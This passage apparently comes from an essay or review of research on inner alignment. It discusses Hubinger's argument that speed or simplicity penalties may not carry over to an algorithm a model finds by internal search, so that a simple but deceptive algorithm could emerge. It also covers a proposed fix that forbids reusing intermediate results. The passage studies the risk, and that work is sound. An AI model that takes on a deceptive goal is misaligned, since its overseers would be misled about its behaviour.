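In the same way, a penalty on a model's total running time may lead the model to use whatever algorithm its internal search finds quickly. Hubinger expects this algorithm to be simple, since simple algorithms are easy to specify. A simple algorithm may be deceptive, for the reason given above. The speed penalty on the whole model would not carry over to the algorithm that determines its behaviour.

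One could try to make the penalty carry over by forbidding a model from reusing intermediate results. The smallest such model would contain the smallest solution to each part of its task, because the parts could not share any work. But it would repeat a calculation every time it needed the result, which would probably make it far too inefficient to be useful. Hubinger also concedes that a preference for simplicity may have the same weakness, since the simplest search might not be a search for the simplest algorithm. He still thinks that favouring speed more would probably improve safety on balance, though it might reduce performance.

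His reply applies only to models that search over algorithms internally. Among the networks examined here, von Oswald and colleagues' sequence models come closest to doing this, but those experiments don't involve a choice between honest and deceptive goals.
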